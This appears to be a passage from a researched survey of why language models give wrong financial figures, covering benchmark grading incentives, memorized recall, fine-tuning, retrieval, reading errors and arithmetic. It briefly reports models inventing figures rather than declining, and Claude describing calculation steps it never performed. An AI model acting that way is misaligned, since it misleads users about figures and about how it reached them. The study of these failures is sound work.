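In finance, grading with a tolerance rewards guessing even more. If the true revenue is equally likely to lie anywhere between 300 and 700 million, a guess of 450 million is almost never exactly right, but a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts it whenever the true figure is between about 409 and 500 million, which is nearly a quarter of the range.

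OpenAI examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but may still score a refusal below a fair answer that contains invented information. This is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the incentive causes, because nobody in the study trained the same model under two grading rules and compared the results. Benchmarks can encourage guessing even if developers don't train on the scores and only keep the model versions that score well, but how strongly this selection affects refusals is an open question.

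Special tests for hallucination already exist, but OpenAI argues that the main benchmarks have to change because a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. The paper accepts that any threshold is arbitrary, since a wrong birthday does less harm than a wrong loan balance, but argues that stating one gives every model the same target. It also concedes that three grades are too few. A revenue figure that is 2% too high and one that is ten times too high both count as wrong, and a hedged range has no grade of its own.

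Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The argument doesn't depend on where the model gets its information, so if a search fails to find the figure, ordinary grading still favors guessing over admitting that the search failed.

### Which figures models remember

The theory predicts that models recall figures well when many texts repeat them and poorly otherwise. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested this on 197,011 revenue figures for 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. They asked each model for a company's revenue in a given financial year. They counted an answer within 10% of the true figure as correct, any other number as a hallucination, and a response without a number as neither.

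The models were far more accurate on recent years than on old ones. Llama-3-70B got the revenue right for 54% of companies in 2017 but for only 6% in 1995, although the SEC has published filings online since that year. The trend also appeared among 430 companies that were listed throughout the 43 years, so changes in the set of listed companies don't explain it. All the main models did slightly worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the years just before. Shah and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps fewer texts about those years existed when developers collected the training data.

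The models also did better on larger companies. When a company's market value was ten times larger, the odds of a right answer were about 2.5 times as high for GPT-4o and 2.7 times as high for Llama-3-70B. Accuracy was also higher for companies that attracted more investors and whose filings were easier to read.

The models also gave more wrong figures for larger companies. The same tenfold difference in size raised the odds of a hallucination by about 10% for GPT-4o and 21% for Llama-3-70B, and by more for two smaller models. For small, obscure companies, the models more often gave no number. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent years. On that view, a familiar name prompts an answer even when the model lacks the figure.

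The results by year are weaker evidence for this idea because they measure wrong answers as a share of all answers that aren't correct, and that share can rise without any extra wrong answers. The comparison by company size doesn't have this problem, because the regression estimates the chance of a wrong figure among all questions. The 10% tolerance also counts many figures from neighboring years as correct, so the true share of exact recall is lower than 54%.

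Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, examined whether economists can trust a model's "forecasts" of events that its training text already covers. They asked GPT-4o for past values, giving it only a name and a date, and measured how far off each answer was. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so they could compare figures it could have seen with figures it could not.

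GPT-4o recalled some well-known economic series almost perfectly. Over 405 months from 1990, its unemployment rates were off by 0.03 percentage points on average, and its daily closing levels for the S&P 500 share index by 0.61%. It recalled monthly changes in US employment much better for recent years. The average error was 66% over the whole period but rounded to zero in the nine years before the model's training cutoff.

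Share prices were harder. Lopez-Lira and colleagues divided companies into fifths by market value and asked the model for their month-end prices. The table shows the average error when the model gave a price, and the percentage of questions for which it gave none. That percentage includes some missing data.

| Period | Smallest fifth: error | Smallest fifth: no price | Largest fifth: error | Largest fifth: no price |
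|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 – Sept. 2023 | 24.7% | 36% | 11.3% | 19% |
| 2014 – Sept. 2023 | 15.2% | 2% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Oct. 2023 – Dec. 2024 (after the cutoff) | 97.8% | 67% | 27.3% | 47% |

The last row comes closest to testing a model with no data. GPT-4o refused much more often, so it had some ability to recognize when it lacked data for a date. Yet it still gave a price for a third of the questions about small companies and more than half of those about large ones. For the S&P 500, it gave a level on 292 of 354 days after the cutoff and was off by 17% on average. Again, it answered more often about better-known names, though it had no more data on them.

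Errors could be large even for a famous company with a long price history. The average error was 0.4% for Meta, whose prices start in 2012, but 36% for Apple, whose prices start in 1990. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute this to the training text containing less data from earlier years. GPT-4o's Apple prices were also nearly all too low, which suggests another possible cause. Many price tables scale old prices down to account for later share splits, and a model that had memorized such a table would understate the original prices.

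Other tests find high recall when they ask about prominent companies in recent years. *Profit Mirage* (2025) asked models 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a given day. Average accuracy on price questions was 85%. A user who gets several right answers to such questions may then trust the chatbot on a small company from 1998.

A model can also come close to the right number without remembering it. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing levels for the two previous days, its average error on dates after the cutoff fell from 17% to 0.64%. It had stayed close to the numbers in the question, but it got the direction of the day's movement right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Asking for the same fact in different words is a better test of recall. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language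 Agents* (2026) does this for company revenues and scores a model's memory by the share of wordings it answers correctly. One wording tells the model to answer "UNKNOWN" if it does not remember the figure.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

The spread of probabilities inside a model could in principle show users when an answer is unreliable. Before its final training, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well, according to a chart that OpenAI reprints. Options that it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward preferred answers. Earlier research that the paper cites also found signals in models' internal activity that help predict whether an answer is right, and some checking systems try to use them.

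A chatbot user sees the model's words but not its internal probabilities. The user can ask the model how sure it is, but the rating it gives is also generated text and may not match those probabilities. Lopez-Lira and colleagues collected such ratings, from 0 to 100, and calculated how they correlated with the size of the error. If high confidence reliably went with small errors, the correlation would be strongly negative.

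For some series, GPT-4o was less confident about the values it got badly wrong. The correlation between its confidence and its error was −0.65 for Microsoft's share price and −0.54 for Apple's. It was only −0.14 for the S&P 500 and 0.09 for unemployment, but the errors on those two series were so small that a weak correlation matters little. After the training cutoff, errors on individual shares were large and varied widely, yet the correlations for the five size groups all lay between −0.03 and 0.04. Refusals may have removed the least confident answers from this comparison. Even so, when GPT-4o did give a price it could not have seen, its confidence rating did not indicate how wrong the price was.

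Models also understate their uncertainty when they forecast, which is a different task from recall because nobody can look up the answer. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the ranges models gave for future share returns were too narrow.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may rate their confidence better, but there is less reason to think their tone has become a useful sign of accuracy. Saturn, a company that sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 18 chatbot models for *Artificial Authority* (2026), using questions that covered tax and pension rules as well as calculations. The answers were wrong or incomplete 57% of the time. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that wrong answers had the same fluent and authoritative tone as right ones.

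### How training on financial text can make it worse

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on specialized examples. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that this can teach a model to sound like a financial report and to invent the figures such a report usually contains.

The study compared Mistral-7B, a small open model that already follows instructions, with two fine-tuned versions of it. The first was trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. The second was also trained on 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. All three models summarized the same 240 short texts. Eighty were excerpts from real 10-K filings, and the rest were synthetic. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half had "weak grounding", meaning they contained no absolute amounts but might include percentages.

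Li and Liu sorted unsupported content into three levels by how hard it is to detect.

| Level | What the summary adds | Example | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, overt | An amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for currency signs next to numbers |
| 2, covert-explicit | An amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | Extract each number and compare it with the source |
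| 3, covert-implicit | A claim that implies a quantity, or an unsupported percentage | "maintained stable debt levels" | Interpret the sentence and compare it with the source |

With weak grounding, the version trained on financial writing invented an amount at the first level in 96.7% of its summaries, and the version with calculation exercises did so in 90.0%. The original model did so in none of the 80 synthetic texts, and Li and Liu count one borderline case among the 40 real excerpts.

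One excerpt reported that data center revenue had risen 142% in a year but gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The version fine-tuned on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which was in the excerpt. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of this version's summaries, whatever the source text was about, and the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97%. Li and Liu call this template injection. By the earlier account, fine-tuning had made a few stock phrases and figures so probable that the model produced them in place of what was in the source text.

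This explains why supplying figures only partly helped. When the texts contained amounts, the rate at the first level fell from 96.7% to 69.2% for the version trained on financial writing and stayed at about 90% for the other. Financial summaries usually include cash flow, so when a source gives revenue but no cash flow, the model adds a cash flow figure from its training. It can also replace a figure that the source does give, as it did with the 142%. The improvement in the version trained on financial writing came entirely from the synthetic texts. On real filings, its rate was 90% with or without amounts in the source.

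The rates for real filings that contain amounts are less reliable than the others. For these filings, the automatic detector also flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, but a manual check found that the flagged summaries had copied the source correctly. Such false positives can hardly occur with weak grounding, since any dollar amount in the summary must have come from somewhere other than the text. The 96.7% is therefore the study's most reliable figure.

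The calculation exercises did improve arithmetic. In a separate test of 50 calculations, the original model got none right, while a version trained only on such exercises came within 1% of the answer in 32% of cases. Li and Liu conclude that this kind of training makes hallucination worse, because the version with the exercises invented amounts in 90.8% of all its summaries, against 82.5% for the version without them. With weak grounding, however, the version without the exercises invented amounts more often. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, but on synthetic texts it kept repeating one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. It is safer to conclude that better arithmetic did not teach the model when to leave a number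 out.

The study tested one small, older model, using largely synthetic training examples and summaries instead of questions, so its rates should not be taken as typical of financial models. Fine-tuning also need not have this effect. Earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues, which OpenAI cites, found that training on new information reduced hallucinations at first and increased them only later. But Li and Liu's training examples never showed the model when to withhold a figure. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own past reports would probably omit such examples too, because finished reports seldom lack a revenue figure.

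## Retrieved documents: finding the passage and reading the figure

A model that has not memorized a company's revenue can still report it correctly if the filing's text is in its input. But filings are long. *AgenticRAG* (2026) counted the tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) in the 84 filings behind a common set of 150 test questions. The filings averaged 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, for a total of 9.8 million tokens. A bank or an investment firm may hold thousands of filings, so a search program has to choose which parts go into the input.

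### From filing to answer

The program first splits each filing into passages, often of a few hundred words, which can damage tables. A financial statement usually gives the years once, in its header row, and the words "in millions" once, above the table. If the program cuts the table in half, the lower half keeps its figures but loses both labels. In the worked example, such a passage might read "Income from operations 60 44", with nothing to show which year each number belongs to. Footnotes are often many pages away from the figures they qualify, so a note that the company has restated a year's revenue will probably end up in a different passage from the revenue.

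The next step is matching. A program called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a database called a vector store keeps the vectors. The program converts the question into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with each passage's vector *p*, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions, with a similarity close to 1. Comparing vectors works better for prose than for a page of digits, which has few words to compare. It is also poor at distinguishing years. A company's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 may repeat whole paragraphs with only the dates and amounts changed, so their vectors are nearly identical and the search can easily return the wrong report. Searching for the exact text "2023" can still return the 2024 report,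 because it also prints the 2023 figures for comparison. Filtering by company and fiscal year helps if the labels follow the convention the user has in mind.

The program then ranks the passages, sometimes after a second model has rescored them, and keeps the best few. Calculating operating margin requires both revenue and operating income. If these are in separate passages and only one is kept, the model receives only one of the two figures. A paragraph of management's discussion about "improved operating margins" may also rank above the income statement because it shares more words with the question.

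Finally, the program places the chosen passages in the input with the question. If it leaves out the name and date of each filing, the model may have no way to tell which year's report a passage came from. To read the passages, the model must find the right row and column, apply the scale and do any calculation. A model that received the half-table above could take 60 as the older figure and 44 as the newer one. With the right revenues, it would then calculate margins of 60 / 400 = 15.0% and 44 / 480 = 9.2%, and make the grounded error of reporting a fall of 5.8 percentage points when the margin had risen by 1.5.

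### FinanceBench

In *FinanceBench*, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) tested models with different amounts of help finding the evidence, which gives a rough idea of how many correct answers are lost at each step. Their dataset has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the US, with answers and supporting text from filings released between 2015 and 2023. They generated 7,983 from templates, using metrics that annotators copied from the financial statements. One of these questions is about Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022. Another 925 come from a list of 25 standard analyst questions, such as whether the company has paid a dividend in the last year. Annotators wrote the remaining 1,323 for particular companies.

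For the test, they drew 50 questions of each of the three types, 150 in all, and labelled every response by hand as right, wrong or refused. Not all of the questions ask for a number. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) later classified the 141 questions whose documents were still usable, and found that 53 ask for a single data point and 47 require a complex calculation.

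The models are from 2023 and long outdated, but the differences between the set-ups are still informative. The last column shows the percentage of attempted questions that the model answered incorrectly.

| What the model received | Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% | 26% |
| Passages from one store for all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% | 41% |
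| Passages from one store for all filings | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% | 78% |
| Passages from a store for the right filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% | 18% |
| Passages from a store for the right filing | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% | 57% |
| The whole filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% | 18% |
| The whole filing | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 22% |
| The pages with the evidence | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% | 15% |

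GPT-4-Turbo answered 29 of the 150 questions correctly when it searched one store of all 360 filings. It answered 75 correctly when the search covered only the right filing, and 128 when the evidence pages were in its input, where it still got 22 wrong. Picking out the right filing therefore accounted for 46 of the failures, and finding the passage within it for another 53. These are net differences, since a model can also miss a question that it answered correctly in another set-up, but they suggest that search caused far more failures than reading did.

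The results by question type support this. Most set-ups did worst on the questions generated from metrics, the most numerical of the three types, but GPT-4-Turbo did best on them when the whole filing was in the input. Islam and colleagues conclude that these questions are difficult partly because the right information is hard to retrieve.

Putting the whole filing in the input has its own problems. Some filings were too long for the models, so the researchers cut them off after 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. The position of the question mattered even more. When the question came after the filing, GPT-4-Turbo got 78% right and Claude 2 got 76%, but when it came before, they got only 25% and 37%. The researchers suspect that the models lost track of the question over thousands of tokens of evidence. With only the evidence pages in the input, the order made little difference, and GPT-4-Turbo did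 slightly better with the question first.

According to the study's abstract, GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions". It refused 68% and answered 13% incorrectly. Llama 2, using the same document store, also answered 19% correctly, but it answered 70% incorrectly.

In this test, retrieval raised GPT-4-Turbo's share of wrong answers, although developers often recommend it as a cure for hallucination. Without documents, the model gave only 5 wrong answers because it refused nearly every question. It gave 20 with passages from the store for all filings and 26 with the whole filing. Its error rate on the questions it attempted was 26% without documents, based on just 19 attempts, and fell below that only when the search was already limited to the right filing. Islam and colleagues did not report a run of Llama 2 without documents. Retrieval can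 remove many more wrong answers from a model that guesses freely from memory, so the same search program could reduce errors in one model and increase them in another.

The totals also do not show how many of the wrong answers were invented. The "wrong" category covers everything from slight miscalculations to made-up legal information, as well as correct answers whose reasoning contradicts the evidence.

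A year later, Bhatia, Nagoudi and colleagues (2024), in *FinTral*, tested their own financial model on the same 150 questions. They had trained Mistral-7B further on financial text and given it a search program covering 30,000 financial documents and functions for arithmetic. It did better than the GPT-4, Claude and Llama models that Islam and colleagues had tested, though the paper shows the results only in a bar chart. The comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the model also differed in its training and calculation functions. The search collection also covered only January 2022 to September 2023, while many FinanceBench questions concern earlier years.

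A more informative comparison in the same study used questions from FinQA and a conversational version of it. Adding both retrieval and tools raised the model's score for exact answers from 0.15 to 0.60. FinQA supplies the relevant page, so the arithmetic functions probably account for much of the gain.

### Search in 2025 and 2026

FinanceBench is still in use, and *Bad Genius* (2026) ran it with GPT-5.4. But only the 150 test questions are public, and they have been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. Some researchers have built new collections, such as the 999 financial indicators from 209 bank documents in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). Others have replaced the fixed collection of filings with the open web, where a system first has to find the document.

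In *FinSearchComp*, Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and chatbot products on 635 questions of this kind, which 70 financial experts helped prepare. The questions require current data, a single historical figure, or an investigation that combines several historical figures. Web search and financial plugins improved the results substantially. On the questions about global markets, Grok 4 with web access did best, at 68.9%, 6.1 percentage points below the human experts. On the questions about Greater China, ByteDance's chatbot DouBao did best, but every system was more than 34 percentage points below the experts.

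According to the project's website, *FinSearchComp Benchmark*, the top models averaged less than 60% on current data, less than 40% on simple historical lookups and less than 20% on complex investigations. An old figure can be harder to find than a current one because many web pages repeat today's share price, while a revenue figure from eight years ago may appear only in an old filing that closely resembles those from adjacent years. ByteDance used the test in its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), which notes that the questions require models to distinguish between precise financial definitions.

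Search helps some models much more than others. *FinNextAssist* (2026) tested eight models on financial research tasks, each with and without search. With search, GPT-5 gained 13.4 points, but four of the eight gained less than one point, and DeepSeek-v3.2 lost 3.2 points. The study's explanation is that unorganized extra evidence can add as much noise as useful information. On a separate test that required systems to find filings on the web and extract figures from them, no web-search baseline scored above 13.30 on any measure. The study's own system reached 52.04 on one measure, which suggests that how a system searches can matter more than whether it can search, though the system's developers had an interest in that conclusion.

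Recent models do better when they have good tools. *FinFIRST* (2026) gave 15 model configurations the same tools and 123 tasks written by finance experts, with a checklist of small requirements for each task. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.59% on the checklist items but passed only 69.11% of the tasks under the strict standard. Overall, the models were worse at calculating and forming the answer than at finding the raw information. FinanceBench showed the opposite pattern, but its tasks and tools differ too much for a direct comparison. In 17.48% of the attempts that reached the correct answer, the evidence was incomplete, so a user could not have fully traced the answer to a source.

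### When the passages are incomplete or wrong

Search often returns passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what models do in this situation, using general rather than financial questions. They call passages sufficient when the text contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the passages support several answers, they must also show which one fits the question. Passages giving two different figures for "2023 revenue" would therefore be insufficient unless they explained which fiscal year each figure covered.

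A passage can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. For example, an annual report may give a revenue figure that the company later restated. A model that repeats the old figure makes an error grounded in the passage, and no check for sufficiency will catch it.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether passages were sufficient to answer each question. Its labels had already matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In one of their three datasets, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

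Models refused less often once they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they refused, especially on questions that combine several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any related text makes a model more confident. Even when the passages were sufficient, wrong answers usually outnumbered refusals, partly because models failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic.

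A system that refuses whenever its passages are insufficient would lose many right answers. The stronger models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages, mostly because they already knew the answer or could supply the missing part. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. An exact revenue figure is much harder to guess, so a financial system would probably lose fewer right answers by refusing.

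Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals, the sufficiency verdict and the answering model's own confidence rating. The system refuses to answer when the predicted risk exceeds a chosen threshold. This raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10% among the questions it answered. The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples with the answer "I don't know". These models often gave more right answers, but still gave wrong answers more often than they refused.

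Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, ran a similar test on annual reports. Their benchmark, FailSafeQA, has 220 examples, each with a question and up to about 25,000 tokens of a 10-K. They added spelling mistakes to the question, shortened it to search terms, or replaced financial terms with everyday language. They also simulated a bad scan of the filing. A good system should still answer in all four cases. In two further cases, the filing was missing or belonged to another question, and the system should say so and decline to answer.

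A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the responses. In the table, the "all versions" column is the share of examples in which the tested model answered acceptably on the original question, on all three rewordings and with the bad scan. The last two columns are the shares of acceptable refusals.

| Model | Original question | All versions | Declined with wrong filing | Declined with no filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
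| o3-mini | 98% | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 86% | 54% | 24% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 83% | 95% | 66% |

The model that answered most dependably, o3-mini, failed to decline properly in 41% of the cases without a suitable filing. Kamble and colleagues describe these responses as fabricated, but some could have been correct answers from memory, since the benchmark's rules also forbid falling back on general knowledge.

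They describe a trade-off between answering (R, the "all versions" column) and holding back (G, the average of the last two columns), and combine the two in one score:

compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

With β = 0.5, the score gives more weight to declining to answer. Palmyra-Fin ranks first with 0.81, and o3-mini scores 0.63. Kamble and colleagues, who chose both the formula and the weight, work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin.

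Across all 24 models, R and G have a weak positive correlation of about 0.4, mainly because several small models are poor at both, so their results don't show that a model has to give up one ability to gain the other. Models that share a base provide better evidence for a trade-off. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both start from the same Qwen model, but the second had further training on worked-out reasoning. They answer about equally well, yet the second declined properly in only 39% of the cases where it should have, against 79% for the first. The two 14-billion-parameter versions show the same contrast. The reasoning training seems to have made these models worse at declining and their answers no more robust.

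Nearly all the models did worse with no filing than with the wrong one, but software can easily detect a failed upload before the question reaches the model. An irrelevant filing is harder to detect. FailSafeQA pairs questions with unrelated filings at random, so the mismatch is often obvious. In practice, a search program is more likely to return the right company's report for the wrong year, which resembles the correct report in nearly every sentence. Palmyra-Fin's 95% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle that case.

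The benchmark is also a weak test of exact figures. The simulated scans got up to 10% of characters wrong. At 10%, a six-digit number would come through without an error only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), yet GPT-4o did as well with the scans as with clean text. Either most of the scans had far fewer errors than that, or most answers didn't depend on particular digits.

### When the right page is already in the input

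*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removes search from the task to measure reading alone. It takes sentences from management's discussion in 10-K filings and hides one number in each, along with its unit. The model must restore the number using the tables from that part of the report, the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences just before and after the gap.

For the invented company, such a sentence might read "Operating income rose by ___ in fiscal 2023". The table shows a rise from 44 million to 60 million, so the answer is 16 million. Since "36%" would also fit the blank, the instructions specify whether to give an amount or a percentage. The scoring program ignores differences in format and rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. This is lenient, since an answer of 500 million would match a true figure of 480 million.

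A number is a fair test only if the tables and text contain enough information to recover it. In a first set of 1,124 numbers from nine companies, financial experts judged 300 to be recoverable. For the main set, which covers 453 S&P 500 companies, Zhang and colleagues used three language models instead of experts and kept the 2,406 numbers that all three judged recoverable.

The table shows the error rates of the same three models by difficulty. The numbers in parentheses are the item counts for each class, first in the expert set and then in the main set.

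| What the answer requires | Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert / main | Claude Sonnet 4, expert / main | GPT-4.1, expert / main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one cell (212 / 1,606) | 3.3% / 8.2% | 3.8% / 3.0% | 6.1% / 8.9% |
| Comparing one metric across periods or categories (58 / 635) | 8.6% / 6.0% | 6.9% / 17.4% | 12.1% / 9.6% |
| Combining two metrics (22 / 135) | 4.5% / 3.7% | 18.2% / 5.9% | 27.3% / 22.2% |
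| Three or more metrics, or several steps (8 / 10) | 25.0% / 10.0% | 62.5% / 20.0% | 62.5% / 70.0% |
| All items (300 / 2,406) | 5.0% / 8.1% | 7.0% / 4.4% | 10.3% / 10.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main influence on reliability. The expert set broadly supports this, but its hardest class has only eight items, so one error changes that class's error rate by 12.5 percentage points. In the main set, however, Gemini made fewer errors when combining two metrics than when copying a single cell. Claude's 17.4% is probably a misprint, because it would imply an overall error rate across the four classes of about 7%, not 4.4%.

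How the researchers chose items affects these rates in both directions. Requiring all three models to agree would have excluded 24 of the 300 numbers that the experts considered recoverable, probably some of the harder ones. It would also have let in 11 numbers that the experts considered unrecoverable, about 4% of those that passed. If the main set contains a similar share of unrecoverable numbers, they could account for most of Claude's 4.4%.

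Many of the remaining errors concern units. In the main set, Gemini restored the value correctly in 97.8% of cases but the unit, such as a dollar or percent sign, in only 93.1%. A missing dollar sign does little harm if the context makes the currency obvious, but the benchmark counts a missing "million" as a wrong value. Llama-3.3-70B often made this mistake, for example by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting its scale errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. The whole table was in the input, so these errors did not come from a search program cutting off the line that gives the scale.

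Other models failed because they didn't connect the right facts. One sentence described a fund that had paid a hidden amount for a 90% interest in a venture, which bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. The correct amount was $20.2 million, because the venture had financed much of the purchase with a mortgage. A table elsewhere in the input listed a debt of $7.2 million for an 18.1% share. Gemini divided the debt by the share to get a total mortgage of about $39.7 million, subtracted this from the price, and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million.

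Zhang and colleagues count every such failure as an "intrinsic hallucination", meaning output that contradicts or misrepresents the supplied text. By the narrower definition, the $55.9 million, which is the correct product of two numbers from the filing, is a grounded error.

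## Calculation inside the model and in code

A model that has the right figures in its input still has to calculate with them, and it has no built-in calculator. Unless it can call one, it predicts likely digits in the same way it predicts likely words.

### How a model does arithmetic

Models can't have memorized every sum, because there are too many. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity recorded during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far each swap moved the model toward the other problem's answer. In Llama 3 8B, the calculation depended on about 200 neurons (individual computing units) in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

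Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. 158 becomes the most likely answer because it satisfies many of these rules at once, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other neurons.

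These rules don't guarantee a correct result. On problems that the model got wrong, many rules applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. Since many of the rules concern the rough size of the result, a wrong answer will probably also have a plausible size.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. In another test, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of any calculation. An analyst therefore can't assume that the working under a figure shows how the model got there.

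Researchers disagree about how orderly the mechanism is. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which uses rotations, much as adding hours turns the hand of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such repeating patterns are only part of a larger collection of rules. Neither account matches the column-by-column method taught in school, which works for numbers of any length.

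Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, which Llama 3 handles as single tokens, but financial statements contain much longer numbers. A model has to write these in several tokens from left to right, although the first digit can depend on the last digits. In 499,873 + 128 = 500,001, the leading 5 comes from a carry that starts at the far right.

### Why long calculations drift

Models usually calculate better when they write out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Each step then builds on the results already in the text, including any mistakes. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) points out that models often make arithmetic mistakes even after breaking a problem into the right steps.

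If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a calculation with n steps is right with probability pⁿ. A five-year deposit that earns interest every quarter takes twenty steps if the model calculates each quarter in turn. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability that the final answer is right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. The formula underestimates the accuracy of a model that checks its work, since the model may find and correct a mistake.

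Rounding can spoil a result even when every step looks right. Suppose a customer deposits 500,000 rupees for five years at 7.1% a year, compounded quarterly. The quarterly rate is 7.1% / 4 = 1.775%, and the interest is

500,000 × (1.01775²⁰ − 1) = 210,873 rupees.

If the model rounds the quarterly rate to 1.78% and does everything else perfectly, it gets 211,572 rupees, which is 699 too much.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

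In November 2022, two research groups published much the same remedy. Gao and colleagues called their version Program-Aided Language models. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, gave the other version its name. The model writes a short program instead of working out the answer, and a code interpreter runs it. For the invented company, the program might look like this:

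```python
revenue = {2022: 400, 2023: 480, 2024: 520}
operating_income = {2022: 44, 2023: 60, 2024: 52}

def margin(year):
    return 100 * operating_income[year] / revenue[year]

print(margin(2023) - margin(2022))
```

The program prints 1.5. The model still has to interpret the question, copy six figures and supply the formula, but it doesn't have to calculate the result.

Suppose the model confuses the fiscal years and writes `margin(2024) - margin(2023)` in the last line. The program prints −2.5 without an error message, because the arithmetic is correct for the years in the code. This is the same grounded error as in the worked example, and an interpreter does not prevent it. The interpreter does stop with an error if the code calls `margin(2021)`, because there is no data for that year. But if the model had typed in an invented revenue for 2021, the program would have used it like any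 other number.

Code can therefore fix only some of the wrong answers. Calculation errors made up at most about half of the repeated FinQA mistakes that Wang analyzed, so an interpreter alone could have corrected roughly half of them at most.

A model can also choose a function that a developer has written and tested, such as one that takes a company and a year and returns the change in margin. The model can no longer get the formula wrong, though it can still pick the wrong function or the wrong year. It also can't answer questions that the developer didn't anticipate. Kolonin and colleagues preferred ready-made functions for their cryptocurrency system because they are easier to verify than code that a model writes on the spot.

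### How much code helps

Chen, Ma and colleagues tested their method mainly with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on five sets of math problems and three of financial questions. It did about 12% better on average than chain-of-thought prompting. According to a summary by PromptHub, a company that makes prompt-management software, the advantage on FinQA was almost 20%, because chain-of-thought reasoning often made errors with figures in the millions. Codex sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments, which Python ignores, so the researchers suppressed the # sign that starts a comment.

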